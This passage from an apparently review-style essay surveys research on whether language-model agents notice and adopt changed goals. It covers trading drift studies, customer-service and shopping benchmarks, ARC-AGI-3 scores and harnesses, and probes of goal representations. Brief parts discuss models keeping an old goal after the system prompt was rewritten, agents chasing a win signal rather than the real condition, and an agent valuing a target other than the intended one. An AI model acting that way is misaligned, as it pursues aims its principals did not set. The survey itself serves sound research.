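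Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by changing the content of the first phase. Most of the drift disappeared when they replaced that content with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, so distance from the original instructions was not the main problem. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's own replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of replaced replies. They concluded that models copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, but they call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. A model that copies random strings also cannot trade, so it gets a high drift score without pursuing profit.

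The copying explanation does fit another result. Firmly worded instructions nearly eliminated drift in runs where the goal never switched and the model only faced pressure from investors and news articles to abandon it. A model can resist that pressure by repeating its earlier moves, so these runs can't show whether it is following the goal or just copying itself. After a switch, repeating earlier moves leads the model to choose the wrong stocks.

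### What the models said their goal was

At the end of the runs that combined a goal switch with pressure from investors, Arike and colleagues asked each model what goal it was following. Another language model sorted the answers into the main goal, the temporary goal, or a mixture. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated the wrong goal. GPT-4o did so less often than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of its runs. The answers closely matched the drift scores.

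GPT-4o mini had apparently lost track of its objective, rather than knowing it and pursuing it badly. But it was asked about its goal after ten steps of trading. If it had kept buying profit stocks, it could have inferred the goal from its own trades, and its answer would be a result of the drift and wouldn't explain it. Asking just after the switch, before the first trade, would have been more informative.

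### Taking over another model's portfolio

All four of those models date from 2024. In March 2026, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer ones and reversed the order of the goals, so that low emissions came first and profit second. They used a single score for each step:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total money.

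A model with 70% of its money in profit stocks and 30% in low-emission stocks scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. If it sells two-thirds of the low-emission stocks and leaves the money idle, the score falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. To reach zero, it has to sell all the low-emission stocks and reinvest the money in profit stocks.

Menon and colleagues changed the goal in three different set-ups, and the results depended heavily on who had played the first phase.

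| Set-up | First phase | How the goal changed | Models that adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal switching | 32 steps by the same model | The prompt had announced the switch in advance | Most newer models, with low drift; not Qwen3-235B or Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Takeover | 32 steps by GPT-4o mini, plus ten after the switch was due | As above | Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten steps |
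| Goal reversal | 15 steps by the same model | The researchers rewrote the system prompt | GPT and Gemini models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning; not Qwen3-235B or Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning |

In the takeover, the newer model continued a conversation in which GPT-4o mini had already failed to switch properly. The test therefore measures whether a model corrects a predecessor's mistake rather than whether it breaks its own habit. Most models correctly identified the new goal and put new money into profit stocks, but they did not sell the old stocks. With a first phase of 16 steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning also consistently reached zero. As before, a longer first phase leaves more to sell.

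The prompt's wording was part of the problem. In a related takeover test without a goal switch, GPT-5-mini drifted noticeably until the researchers stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held. It then followed the goal consistently. Most other models improved little or not at all with this clarification.

The type of task also mattered. Menon and colleagues built a second simulation in which the model orders a queue of emergency patients and has to put insured patients first. After a takeover in this simulation, only Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully. The researchers suspect that more models recovered because the task was simpler. A queue may also be easier to correct because the model only has to sort it again, whereas a portfolio keeps its old contents until the model sells them.

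Goal reversal comes closest to openly replacing the goal, but the researchers edited the system prompt at the top of the conversation and sent no message about the change. A model that read the whole conversation would find an instruction to cut emissions followed by 15 steps in which it had apparently disobeyed. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept maximising profit. They may have overlooked the new prompt or taken their own earlier actions as a sign of what the user really wanted. They also received messages in the second phase that pressed them toward profit, so habit alone does not explain why they kept to the old goal.

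GPT-4o mini kept pursuing whichever goal came first, profit or low emissions, so a preference for one of them can't easily explain its failures. Such a preference could in principle explain some of the other failures.

### Customers who move on to another request

Goals change more naturally in customer service. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) has 315 tasks in banking, retail and air travel, many adapted from an earlier benchmark. A language model plays the customer and works through a list of goals. In one task, the customer asks the agent to unlock a bank card and then wants to dispute a $149.99 charge.

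There are three recovery times, which are the numbers of turns from the customer's new request until the agent acknowledges it, calls a relevant tool, and achieves the new goal. If the customer makes the new request at turn 10 and these events happen at turns 12, 13 and 15, the recovery times are 2, 3 and 5 turns. The recovery rate is the share of changes that the agent acknowledges without transferring the customer to a human, whether or not it achieves the new goal.

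The table shows results for the airline and retail tasks written for this benchmark. The task score gives partial credit for taking correct actions, following policy and passing on the right information.

| Tasks | Model | Recovery rate | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 92.2% | 59.5% |
| Airline | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.2% | 69.9% |
| Airline | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.6% | 40.0% |
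| Retail | GPT-4o | 88.0% | 50.7% |
| Retail | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.5% | 79.6% |
| Retail | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.5% | 51.3% |

GPT-4o recovered more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the airline tasks but had a lower task score. On the retail tasks, their recovery rates were nearly equal, but their task scores differed by 29 points. Evidently, an agent could notice a new request and still handle it poorly.

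Rana and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Flash often continued with its earlier plan for several turns. The 48.6% does not measure this directly, because an agent that understands the new request and transfers the customer to a human also counts as not having recovered. Many of the changes also don't require the agent to abandon the earlier goal. The simulated customer often makes the new request after getting help with the first one, or when the agent asks whether there is anything else, and a customer who asked to unlock a card still wants it unlocked after disputing a charge.

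### Would the answer have satisfied the old request?

*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, September 2026) introduced staleness, a measure of how often an agent's failed answers fit the old goal. Its benchmark, Drift-Bench++, uses online shopping and customer-service tasks in which the simulated user's wishes may change. Among failed runs where a change altered the right answer, staleness is the share whose final answer would have satisfied the request as it stood before the last such change.

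Suppose a shopper wants black jeans in size 3X-Large for under $20, then decides on grey instead. An agent that buys a black pair meeting all the original conditions has given a stale answer. One that buys a grey pair for $35 has failed in an ordinary way, because that pair satisfies neither request. If an agent fails 50 of 100 runs with such a change, the researchers check each failed answer against the old request. If 20 would have passed, staleness is 20/50, or 40%. Another agent might also fail 50 of 100 runs but give only four stale answers, for a staleness of 8%. The two agents have the same success rate, but the first one's failures satisfy the old request five times as often.

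The reasoning works best when the old and new requests conflict, as black and grey do, but some changes in Drift-Bench++ only add a condition. If the shopper now also wants faux fur, an agent could search for it, misread a product page and buy a pair without it. The answer would count as stale because it still satisfies the old request, even though the agent was pursuing the new goal.

Staleness can also be high when performance is better, as with GPT-5.5 on the retail tasks, because the measure leaves out successful runs. The last column multiplies the failure rate by staleness to estimate the share of all runs with a relevant change that ended in a stale answer.

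| How GPT-5.5 worked | Succeeded after a change | Staleness | Stale answers, share of all changed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without asking questions | 27% | 62% | 46% |
| Asking questions freely | 55% | 83% | 37% |
| With notes, checks and lessons from earlier runs | 74% | 77% | 20% |

Asking questions reduced the number of stale answers but raised staleness, their share of failures, by 21 points. It seems to have prevented other kinds of failure even more effectively.

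Across five models and these three ways of working, staleness ranged from 6% to 11% in online shopping and from 34% to 83% in the retail tasks. The benchmark's rules may explain much of this gap. The user's wishes cannot change after a purchase in online shopping, but they can change after the agent has altered an order in the retail tasks. An agent succeeds in the retail tasks by completing the actions that the current request requires, so one that finished the old request, noticed the change and then failed at the new request could still count as stale.

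The agent is also not told about these changes, unlike in the trading and customer-service studies. It has to discover a new wish by asking or by having a proposal rejected. With the standard simulated user, a change can take effect just before the researchers' program judges the agent's first proposal. Each rejection uses up some of the user's limited patience, and only 30% of rejections come with a hint. Some outdated answers must therefore come from agents that had little chance to learn the new wish, and it would be unfair to call those answers perseveration.

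When DeepSeek V4 Pro could ask questions freely, its success rate on the retail tasks was 87% without goal changes and 68% with them. But the final request differs between the two conditions, so some of the drop may be because the new request is harder.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, avoid this difficulty much as XLand's wiped copy does. Their benchmark, IntentFlux, gives a model the same final task either in a single message or through a conversation in which the user revises and withdraws requirements, so only the history differs. Across eight models, fully correct answers were significantly less common after the conversation. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, also found that performance dropped substantially in several families of models when they turned fixed tasks into conversations with changing requests.

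The comparison is harder to interpret than in XLand because a conversation also spreads the requirements over several messages, so a model can miss one without following an outdated one. In a separate set of 627 cases, though, the average IntentFlux score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the conversations included more replaced and withdrawn information. On another set, the average rose from 0.367 to 0.467 when the model had to list the current requirements before answering. This list serves much the same purpose as the list of active rules in some Baba Is You harnesses.

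### Obedience or attention to the world?

One could object that these experiments test obedience. In the trading and customer-service tests, a prompt or a customer tells the model what to aim for, whereas in Baba Is You, the rule FLAG IS WIN determines what wins whether or not anyone tells the player to pursue it. Developers train models extensively to follow instructions, so a model might change goals promptly when told to but still walk to the flag after the rule on the board has changed.

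The objection applies most strongly to XLand, where the agent received the new goal as an input at every step, though it still had to recognise from the picture when the goal was satisfied. The objection applies less to the trading switch. The prompt supplied the rule, but the model had to look up a fact about the fund in the simulation to find out when the rule took effect.

Menon and colleagues also tested separately whether models follow the system prompt when the user contradicts it. They put a profit goal in the system prompt, followed it immediately with a user message asking for low emissions, and recorded which goal each model pursued. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini always followed the system prompt, Qwen3-235B did so next most often, and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly followed the user. Yet Qwen3-235B did worse than Gemini in goal reversal, where it consistently ignored the rewritten prompt. Adapting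 to a new goal must therefore depend on more than respecting the system prompt. The preceding 15 steps, or the pressure that came with them, must have had an effect that the separate test does not capture.

A model can also fail to adopt a new goal for reasons other than habit. If it is told to put insured patients ahead of sicker ones, it may resist because the goal conflicts with its values. A puzzle rule that makes walls the target creates no such conflict.

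For these reasons, success with a stated goal is a poor guide to success in games. It shows that a model can change direction after a long history once it knows the new goal. Unannounced changes are harder to handle, as shown by AdaExploreBench, where most agents missed the reversals. A fairer test of attention to the win condition would keep the instruction constant, for instance "win the game", so that the model could learn only from the game itself that the win condition had changed.

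## ARC-AGI-3: games that never state the win condition

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle games released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs yearly competitions in abstract reasoning. Every model gets the same short instruction, to win the game, but is never told what counts as winning. The player has to discover what the controls do, how the objects behave and what completes a level.

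The launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games played on a 64 by 64 grid of cells in 16 colours, which changes only when the player acts. A game offers up to seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. The designers left out words, numbers, pictures of familiar things and conventions like green for "go", so players can't rely much on what symbols usually mean. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is easy enough that random moves sometimes win it.

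Twenty-five of the games are public. ARC Prize keeps the rest private, using 55 of them to test commercial models and the other 55 for its competition.

### What changes from one level to the next

*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes ls20, a game from a preview version of the benchmark. In the first level, the player uses an object that changes the shape of a key, and the right shape opens the exit. The second level adds tiles that refill a limited supply of moves. The third makes the key's colour matter too, and by the eighth the player sees only part of the board. The only feedback on the goal is that the next level appears.

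A player who concludes from level 1 that only the key's shape matters for opening the exit will get stuck on level 3. That conclusion was incomplete rather than outdated. If the key always had to match in every respect, the win condition never changed, and level 3 revealed a part of it that level 1 could not.

In other games the goal clearly stays the same and later levels only add mechanics. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows a game where black pieces move together with their mirror images and the player has to cover every yellow target. Level 3 adds a mirror line that the player can move, but the goal is still to cover the targets. In the earlier notation, this changes *T* but not *W*.

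ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can infer an unstated win condition and revise that inference between levels. It does not test whether the agent can break an established habit partway through a level. Later levels generally keep the earlier elements, so what an agent has correctly learned stays true and usually remains useful. The agent can also see which level it is on, which helps it judge when to look for something new.

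### Scoring by the number of actions

ARC Prize scores a completed level by comparing the number of actions the agent used, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)².

Ten members of the public tried each game. The baseline for a level is the number of actions taken by a slightly better than average player among those who completed it. If that player needed 10 actions and the agent needs 100, the agent scores (10/100)², or 1%. According to the paper's text, the maximum score on a level is 115%, but the formula as printed allows 132%.

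Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. Suppose the baseline is 20 actions on every level, and an agent completes the first three levels in 20, 40 and 40 actions before getting stuck. Its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 15%.

This agent completed three of five levels and was always at least half as efficient as the baseline, so an agent can understand a fair amount and still score low. Official runs also stop an agent once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level, and it gets nothing for that level even if it would have worked out the goal later.

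The claim that people can solve all the games means only that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

### From under 1% to 100%

The best of four leading models scored 0.50% at launch, and eight months later a model scored 100%. The table combines the launch paper's figure with selected scores from ARC Prize's running list, *Results*.

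| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

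Several smaller models from October and November scored below 6%. An updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81%, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% and Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 2.55%. Inkling 2 Small had scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, where a model infers a rule from worked examples and never has to act. Skill at inferring rules from examples evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can find them by experiment.

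The list omits the harness used for each score, which makes some comparisons unreliable. ARC Prize now uses two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

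TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored using the Standard harness. The fairer figure for Astra is 62.7%, which is still a very large rise in two months. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 also used a provider adapter to score 100%.

### Winning a level with the wrong theory

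In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 attempts by the two models at the public games. The models had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the private games. Coding agents compared each model's reasoning with a written strategy for the game, and a person checked the findings.

The most common failure was to see what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint. This gave it a decent grasp of *T*, but it had almost no grasp of *W* because it never worked out that the task was to turn the container and dip it to recreate a target picture.

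The models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 played ls20, the game with the key, as if it were Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. Elsewhere, models mistook games for Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban. This resembles semantic inertia, but the misleading association came from the look of the board rather than from a word, and it arose even though the games had no letters or familiar pictures.

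The third failure is the most relevant to changing win conditions. In ka59, Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported the active character. The mistake didn't matter on that level. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus decided that it should click each target to fill it, and never recovered.

ARC Prize gives ar25, another mirror game, as a second case, but it fits less well. Opus correctly identified the mirrored movement in level 1. In level 2 it discovered that it could move the mirror line, though only at step 227, and then invented rules about punching holes. Its first theory was correct but incomplete, so it had trouble extending the theory, not giving it up.

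Opus's behaviour in ka59 is closer to relying on the memorised rule FLAG IS WIN in Baba Is You than to perseveration, because the rule Opus carried forward had never been true.

The case also shows the difference between a win condition and a win signal, which is the evidence an agent receives that it has succeeded. Here the signal was the arrival of the next level. Opus received it in level 1 and drew the wrong conclusion about how the game worked. The software can also signal a win when the condition hasn't been met. *Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026) found that a fault in the public games could be recorded as a win. Until that happens, an agent that pursues the signal looks the same as one that pursues the condition.

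### How much could the models remember?

GPT-5.5 often named the right idea and then dropped it. In ar25, it noticed the mirror effect but went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. ARC Prize concluded that Opus committed too firmly to wrong theories, while GPT-5.5 had trouble settling on any.

The harness may explain part of this. OpenAI found with GPT-5.6 Sol that the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history could hold at most about 42 boards. A model could therefore easily lose a theory, or the evidence for it, before needing it on the next level.

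Han and colleagues measured how much such limits matter by running GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games and improving its harness one step at a time.

| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness, boards as text | 13.33 |
| Boards as images | 47.32 |
| More actions and time | 51.66 |
| One continuous conversation, with summaries | 65.82 |
| Two files of notes, and advice to build a revisable model of the game | 70.05 |
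| Access to every past image | 94.10 |
| Exact colour values of chosen pixels | 99.00 |

The model was the same in every row, so an inability to infer goals cannot explain most of its early failure. Access to past images added 24 points, as one would expect if the hard part is checking a new theory against old evidence. The notes and the advice about building a model of the game were introduced together and added only four points combined.

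The improvement from switching from text to images is harder to interpret. Text worked about as well as images in the finished harness, so an inability to read text boards may not explain the improvement. A text board takes about 4,000 tokens and an image about 308, so images may have helped partly by letting the model remember more. Claude Opus 5 scored 100 with the same harness and 40.68 with the official one.

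For Astra, too, memory mattered more than reasoning effort. With the Provider Adapter it scored 96.7% even with no reasoning, compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, it did better with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%), perhaps because a model that can't reason privately writes more of its thinking into the reply, which this harness keeps.

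It is still unclear which harness is fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a reply from François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, who accepts general settings available to every developer but not harnesses made for the benchmark. That rule seems sensible for ranking models. But a harness that makes a model forget what it has seen is a poor choice for testing whether the model can revise its idea of the goal, however the harness is classified.

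### Astra's shorthand

The change in how models played was already visible in July, when Claude Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten before, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 also rewrote tasks as algebra and worked out equations for reflections, which researchers had not seen a model do before.

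GPT-6 Astra took this further in September by keeping notes in a private shorthand that recorded objects, positions, rules and unfinished plans. One note from the game s5i5 reads `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`. It lists, in order, changes to two mechanisms that Astra identified by their colour numbers. Another note records which cell to click for each operation. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but less precisely.

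In runs with the Provider Adapter, Astra outperformed the median human on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands the mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games. The finding agrees with DiG-bench, where Gemini 3.1 Pro also had more trouble discovering the rules and goals than carrying out the moves.

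The published notes are better evidence about mechanics than about goals. The four examples ARC Prize published record the state of the board, a plan, the controls, and the player's position at a given turn, but none includes the condition for completing the level. Astra must have worked that out, since it could hardly have beaten people on nearly every level by luck. The examples do not show when it did so or how many wrong goals it tried first.

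A run with an experimental harness called PRO-LONG shows revision more clearly. The harness let Astra write and run code, somewhat as TheoryCoder does in Baba Is You. In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program for finding its way, then added one for combat, another for moving patrols, and a script that compared its predictions with what happened on the board. It was correcting and extending a theory as the game required, but the additions ARC Prize lists again concern how things behave rather than what counts as winning.

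### When models revise their own harness

A model might revise its harness, the program through which it plays, as well as its theory of one game. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had each model write a harness, see the scores and records from five public games, and rewrite the program twice without human help. They then ran all three versions on the 20 other public games. They did this 27 times, with three runs for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort.

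The two revisions raised the average score by 8.42 points on the five games that the models had learned from, but by only 2.80 on the others. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller figure runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the revisions may not have helped on new games on average. Scores on those games rose in 15 runs and fell in 12. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol replaced a continuous chain of responses with separate calls and limited notes. This more or less recreated the forgetting that OpenAI had found in the official harness, and the score fell from 43.95 to 21.99.

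The models could have kept an earlier version of the harness, but none did. If they had kept whichever version scored highest on the five games, the average gain on the others would have been 4.53 points, and nine of the 27 runs would have ended with the original harness. Lehmann and Vahdati thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it still needs a fresh test. The models changed their method every time, even when the evidence favoured leaving it alone, which is nearly the opposite of perseveration.

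Harnesses that people help to design can have the same weakness. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. Later designs reached 100 on all the public games with Opus 5, but the harnesses Opus 5 built for itself at the same reasoning effort averaged 39.95 on the 20 new games. The gap may be closing, since GPT-6 Astra's own harnesses scored between 92.6 and 97.6. However, the games had been public for months, and Astra's training data may have included some of them.

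## What the designs can and cannot separate

An agent that keeps walking to the flag after reaching it no longer wins the game may have missed the change, misread it, failed to find a way to the new target, or kept pursuing the old target despite knowing it had changed. The tests differ in which of these causes they can rule out. Text adventures have no row in the table below because no published study has replaced a quest partway through a game.

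| Test | Who makes the change | Announced or silent | What changes | Can the old strategy still be carried out? | Does the harness report the active rules? | Unchanged control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloos and colleagues, plans from pictures | Player | Announced | Win condition and dynamics | No earlier strategy in the level | No, only in the picture | No |
| Paglieri and colleagues, Baba Is AI in text | Player | Announced | Win condition and dynamics | Rarely an earlier one | Yes | No |
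| Xu and colleagues, tier 3 | Player | Announced | Mostly dynamics | Depends on the level | Yes | No |
| *Baba is Agent*, original game | Player | Announced | Win condition and dynamics | Rarely an earlier one | Yes, with any path to a win | No |
| Haznitrama and colleagues, card sorting | Experimenter | Silent | Which answer is right | Yes | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues, AdaExploreBench | Experimenter | Silent | Which action earns most | Yes, and it is still right about half the time | No | Yes |
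| Ye, office tools | Experimenter | Silent | Dynamics | Yes, but the tools fail | No | Yes |
| Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, Grid Game | Game | Partly logged | Dynamics | Yes, less reliably | Some events | Not for drift |
| Singh and colleagues, AGNI | Experimenter, before the run | Silent | Dynamics | The agent can try it, but it fails | Only in a disclosed version | Yes |
| Arike and colleagues, trading | Schedule in the prompt | Announced in advance | Win condition | Yes | No, the model checks the fund's size | Partly, a run with one goal |
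| XLand | Experimenter | Announced | Win condition | Yes | Yes, the current goal | Copy with its memory wiped |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Game, between levels | Silent | Mostly dynamics | Usually | No | No |

### The missing combination

To show that an agent kept an outdated target, a test needs a change in the win condition, an old target that the agent can still reach, and matching runs without the change. If the old target were out of reach, an agent that had not updated its target would have to do something else and might appear to have adapted.

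Among the tests of language models, AdaExploreBench comes closest to measuring redirection in a game, but its results provide little evidence about it because the agent never has to find its way to a target. XLand has targets and a good control, but its agents were not language models. The Baba Is You tests seldom give the agent an earlier target that it could keep pursuing.

If a harness lists ROCK IS WIN among the active rules and the agent still goes to the flag, the agent probably didn't fail for lack of information. The same failure is harder to explain after a silent change, because the agent may not have known that the rule was different.

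Ye's office tasks show why an unchanged control matters. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed 34% of the time after a switch to new tools and 6% of the time without one, so the switch accounts for only about 28 percentage points.

### Why an agent might fail to redirect

Suppose that the flag used to win and the rock now does. The possible explanations for a failure predict different answers and movements.

| Explanation | What the agent names as the win condition | Where it goes | What would help |
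|---|---|---|---|
| It did not notice the change | Flag | Flag | Saying that something has changed |
| It noticed but inferred the wrong rule | Another object | To that object, or searching | Stating the new rule |
| It knew the rule but could not plan | Rock | Toward the rock, without arriving | Supplying a route |
| It knew the rule but kept the old target | Rock | Flag | None of these |

The published results include examples of most of these explanations. In AGNI, GPT-5.5 did not recognise the problem in about a fifth of runs. Some of Alderete and colleagues' agents noticed that the machine's rule had changed but named all five objects as the cause. When Ahmed and colleagues gave o1 a correct program for the game and an outline of the winning plan, it still lost four of 13 levels. Clear cases of the last explanation are the hardest to find. Models that took over a portfolio often named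 the new goal but kept the old stocks, though some may have misunderstood what the budget included.

An agent can also fail earlier by misreading the board. Haznitrama and colleagues call such errors grounding failures and separate them from failures of the ability under test.

Counting the errors that follow the old rule does not settle which explanation is right. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that, in card sorting, every model tested except DeepSeek made more perseverative errors than other errors, while people did the opposite. This could reflect rigidity, but the study counts any error caused by applying the old rule after a switch as perseverative. That would include the unavoidable first error, so a player with perfect reasoning could make only perseverative errors. The same models also found the first rule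 in fewer rounds than people did, so perseverative errors may have outnumbered the others only because the models made few random mistakes.

Looking at how the errors change over time is more useful. If an agent is gradually giving up a habit, errors that follow the old rule should become rarer as evidence for the new one builds up. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), apparently a later version of the study by de Langis and colleagues, found this decline in people but not in the models it tested. Those models may have had a strong habit, or may equally have learned nothing from the feedback and so had no new rule to follow.

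### An agent that really wants the flag

Two very different kinds of agent could name the rock as the winning object, be able to reach it, and still walk to the flag.

One agent keeps walking to the flag out of habit, because that worked before, and the walk serves no goal. The other values flags for their own sake. It notices that the rule has changed and understands the new one, but carries on because it was never trying to win. It fails to redirect because it has a stable goal and pursues it well.

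An agent may fail to redirect because of habit, ignorance or poor planning, so the failure alone is not evidence of a fixed goal. It is also not evidence of weak goal-directedness, where behaviour follows a pattern instead of being organised around an outcome, because the agent that values flags is as goal-directed as one that values winning. Redirection tests whether an agent's target changes with the win condition, not how strongly the agent pursues that target.

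Blocking the usual path to the flag would help separate an agent that is repeating a pattern from one that is trying to reach the flag. The first would walk into the obstacle, while the second would find a way around it.

Models may also tend to repeat whatever they have solved, regardless of the target. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let five models choose which of six potions to brew over 144 trials. People gradually learned a range of recipes, while most models either kept making one potion they had already learned to brew or did surprisingly badly. The rules never changed and nobody had assigned a goal, so returning to the same potion was not a failure to switch to a new goal. An agent that returns to the flag might also just be repeating what it has already solved.

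### Going to whatever is labelled WIN

Success is ambiguous too. An agent that switches from the flag to the rock may be trying to win, or it may have learned to go to whatever object the board labels WIN.

*AutoLibra* (2025) describes a method for turning people's comments on agents into measures of the agents' behaviour. It includes a prompt for Baba Is AI that shows how far the second approach can go, since the prompt is a recipe for playing the game. If a WIN rule is active and the way is clear, the agent should move to the winning object. If a wall blocks the way, it should break WALL IS STOP or, if that rule is out of reach, push a different noun into BABA IS YOU. If no WIN rule is active, it should form one by pushing a noun into place, then go to the object the noun names.

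An agent that followed this recipe would head for the rock instead of the flag as soon as ROCK IS WIN replaced FLAG IS WIN, and so would the search program in Xu and colleagues' system. Both could do this using only the WIN label, without any other notion of winning.

In the normal game of Baba Is You, the label determines what wins, so an agent that follows the label can't be distinguished from one that pursues winning. The difference appears only when the label and the result differ. For example, an experimenter could leave FLAG IS WIN on the board but secretly make the rock end the level. An agent that follows the label would keep returning to the flag, whereas one that pursues winning should eventually try something else. Even this second agent might be pursuing the message that announces a win rather than the win itself.

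### A key that opens nothing

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how a model treats an object that looks like a goal but has no use. They also examined the model's internal activations for information about the real goal. The win condition never changed in their study, but similar measurements could add useful information to a test in which it does.

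The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. It moved one cell at a time through a grid written as text, with the whole board visible, and had to reach the cell marked G in as few steps as possible. On plain boards, it chose the best move less often as the boards grew and the walls became denser. Rotating, reflecting or transposing a board, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the agent was not just favouring certain directions or layouts.

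The researchers then added keys and doors. In the first version, a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to collect a key to open it. The agent reached the goal every time, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal.

The second version had no door, so the key was useless. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17%. Of its few non-optimal moves, 75% went toward the key. That 75% needs a baseline, which the study does not give, because about half of all directions on an open board usually bring an agent closer to any given object.

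In the third version, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent took the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key on the board and 75.5% of runs on the same board without it. Arghal and colleagues say that the key lowered success, but these percentages fit 49 or 98 pairs of runs better than the stated 100. The gap would then be two or four runs, which could easily be chance. They also do not report how often the agent took the same path when there was no key on it, so part of the 67.3% may be a preference for that side of the board.

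The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games and doesn't always suppress this association, which would be a form of semantic inertia. But their prompt also said that the key could unlock doors and stressed, under the label "Important", that the agent must pick it up before opening one. The model may have overapplied this instruction when there was no door. Keeping the instruction but replacing the key with a meaningless symbol would show how much the word "key" contributed to the behavior.

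Whatever caused the detour to the key, the agent nearly always went on to the goal in the second version, so the key had not replaced the goal.

### Looking for the goal inside the model

An agent can make a wrong move because it has the wrong goal or because it is mistaken about where things are, and observers often cannot tell which from behaviour alone. To investigate this, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small separate classifiers that predict something from a model's activations.

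They recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason. The probe took these activations and the coordinates of one cell, and predicted whether that cell held the agent, the goal, a wall, open space or padding outside the board. Repeating this for every cell produced a map of the board as the model seemed to represent it.

The better of two kinds of probe identified about 70% of cells correctly. It identified walls poorly but reliably found the region around the goal. Its top prediction for the goal's location was less than two steps off on average, even on the largest boards (15 cells wide).

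The researchers then checked whether moves that were wrong on the real board would have been right on the decoded map. For example, if the goal is straight above the agent but the map places it above and to the left, a step to the left is wrong on the board but right on the map. On average, 57.9% of wrong moves were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the board rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

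This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive. On a board with few walls, two of the four directions often shorten the path, so a wrong move has a fair chance of fitting a slightly different map by luck. Averaged across the five board sizes, the real board also predicted the agent's moves better than the map did (about 87% against 82.5%).

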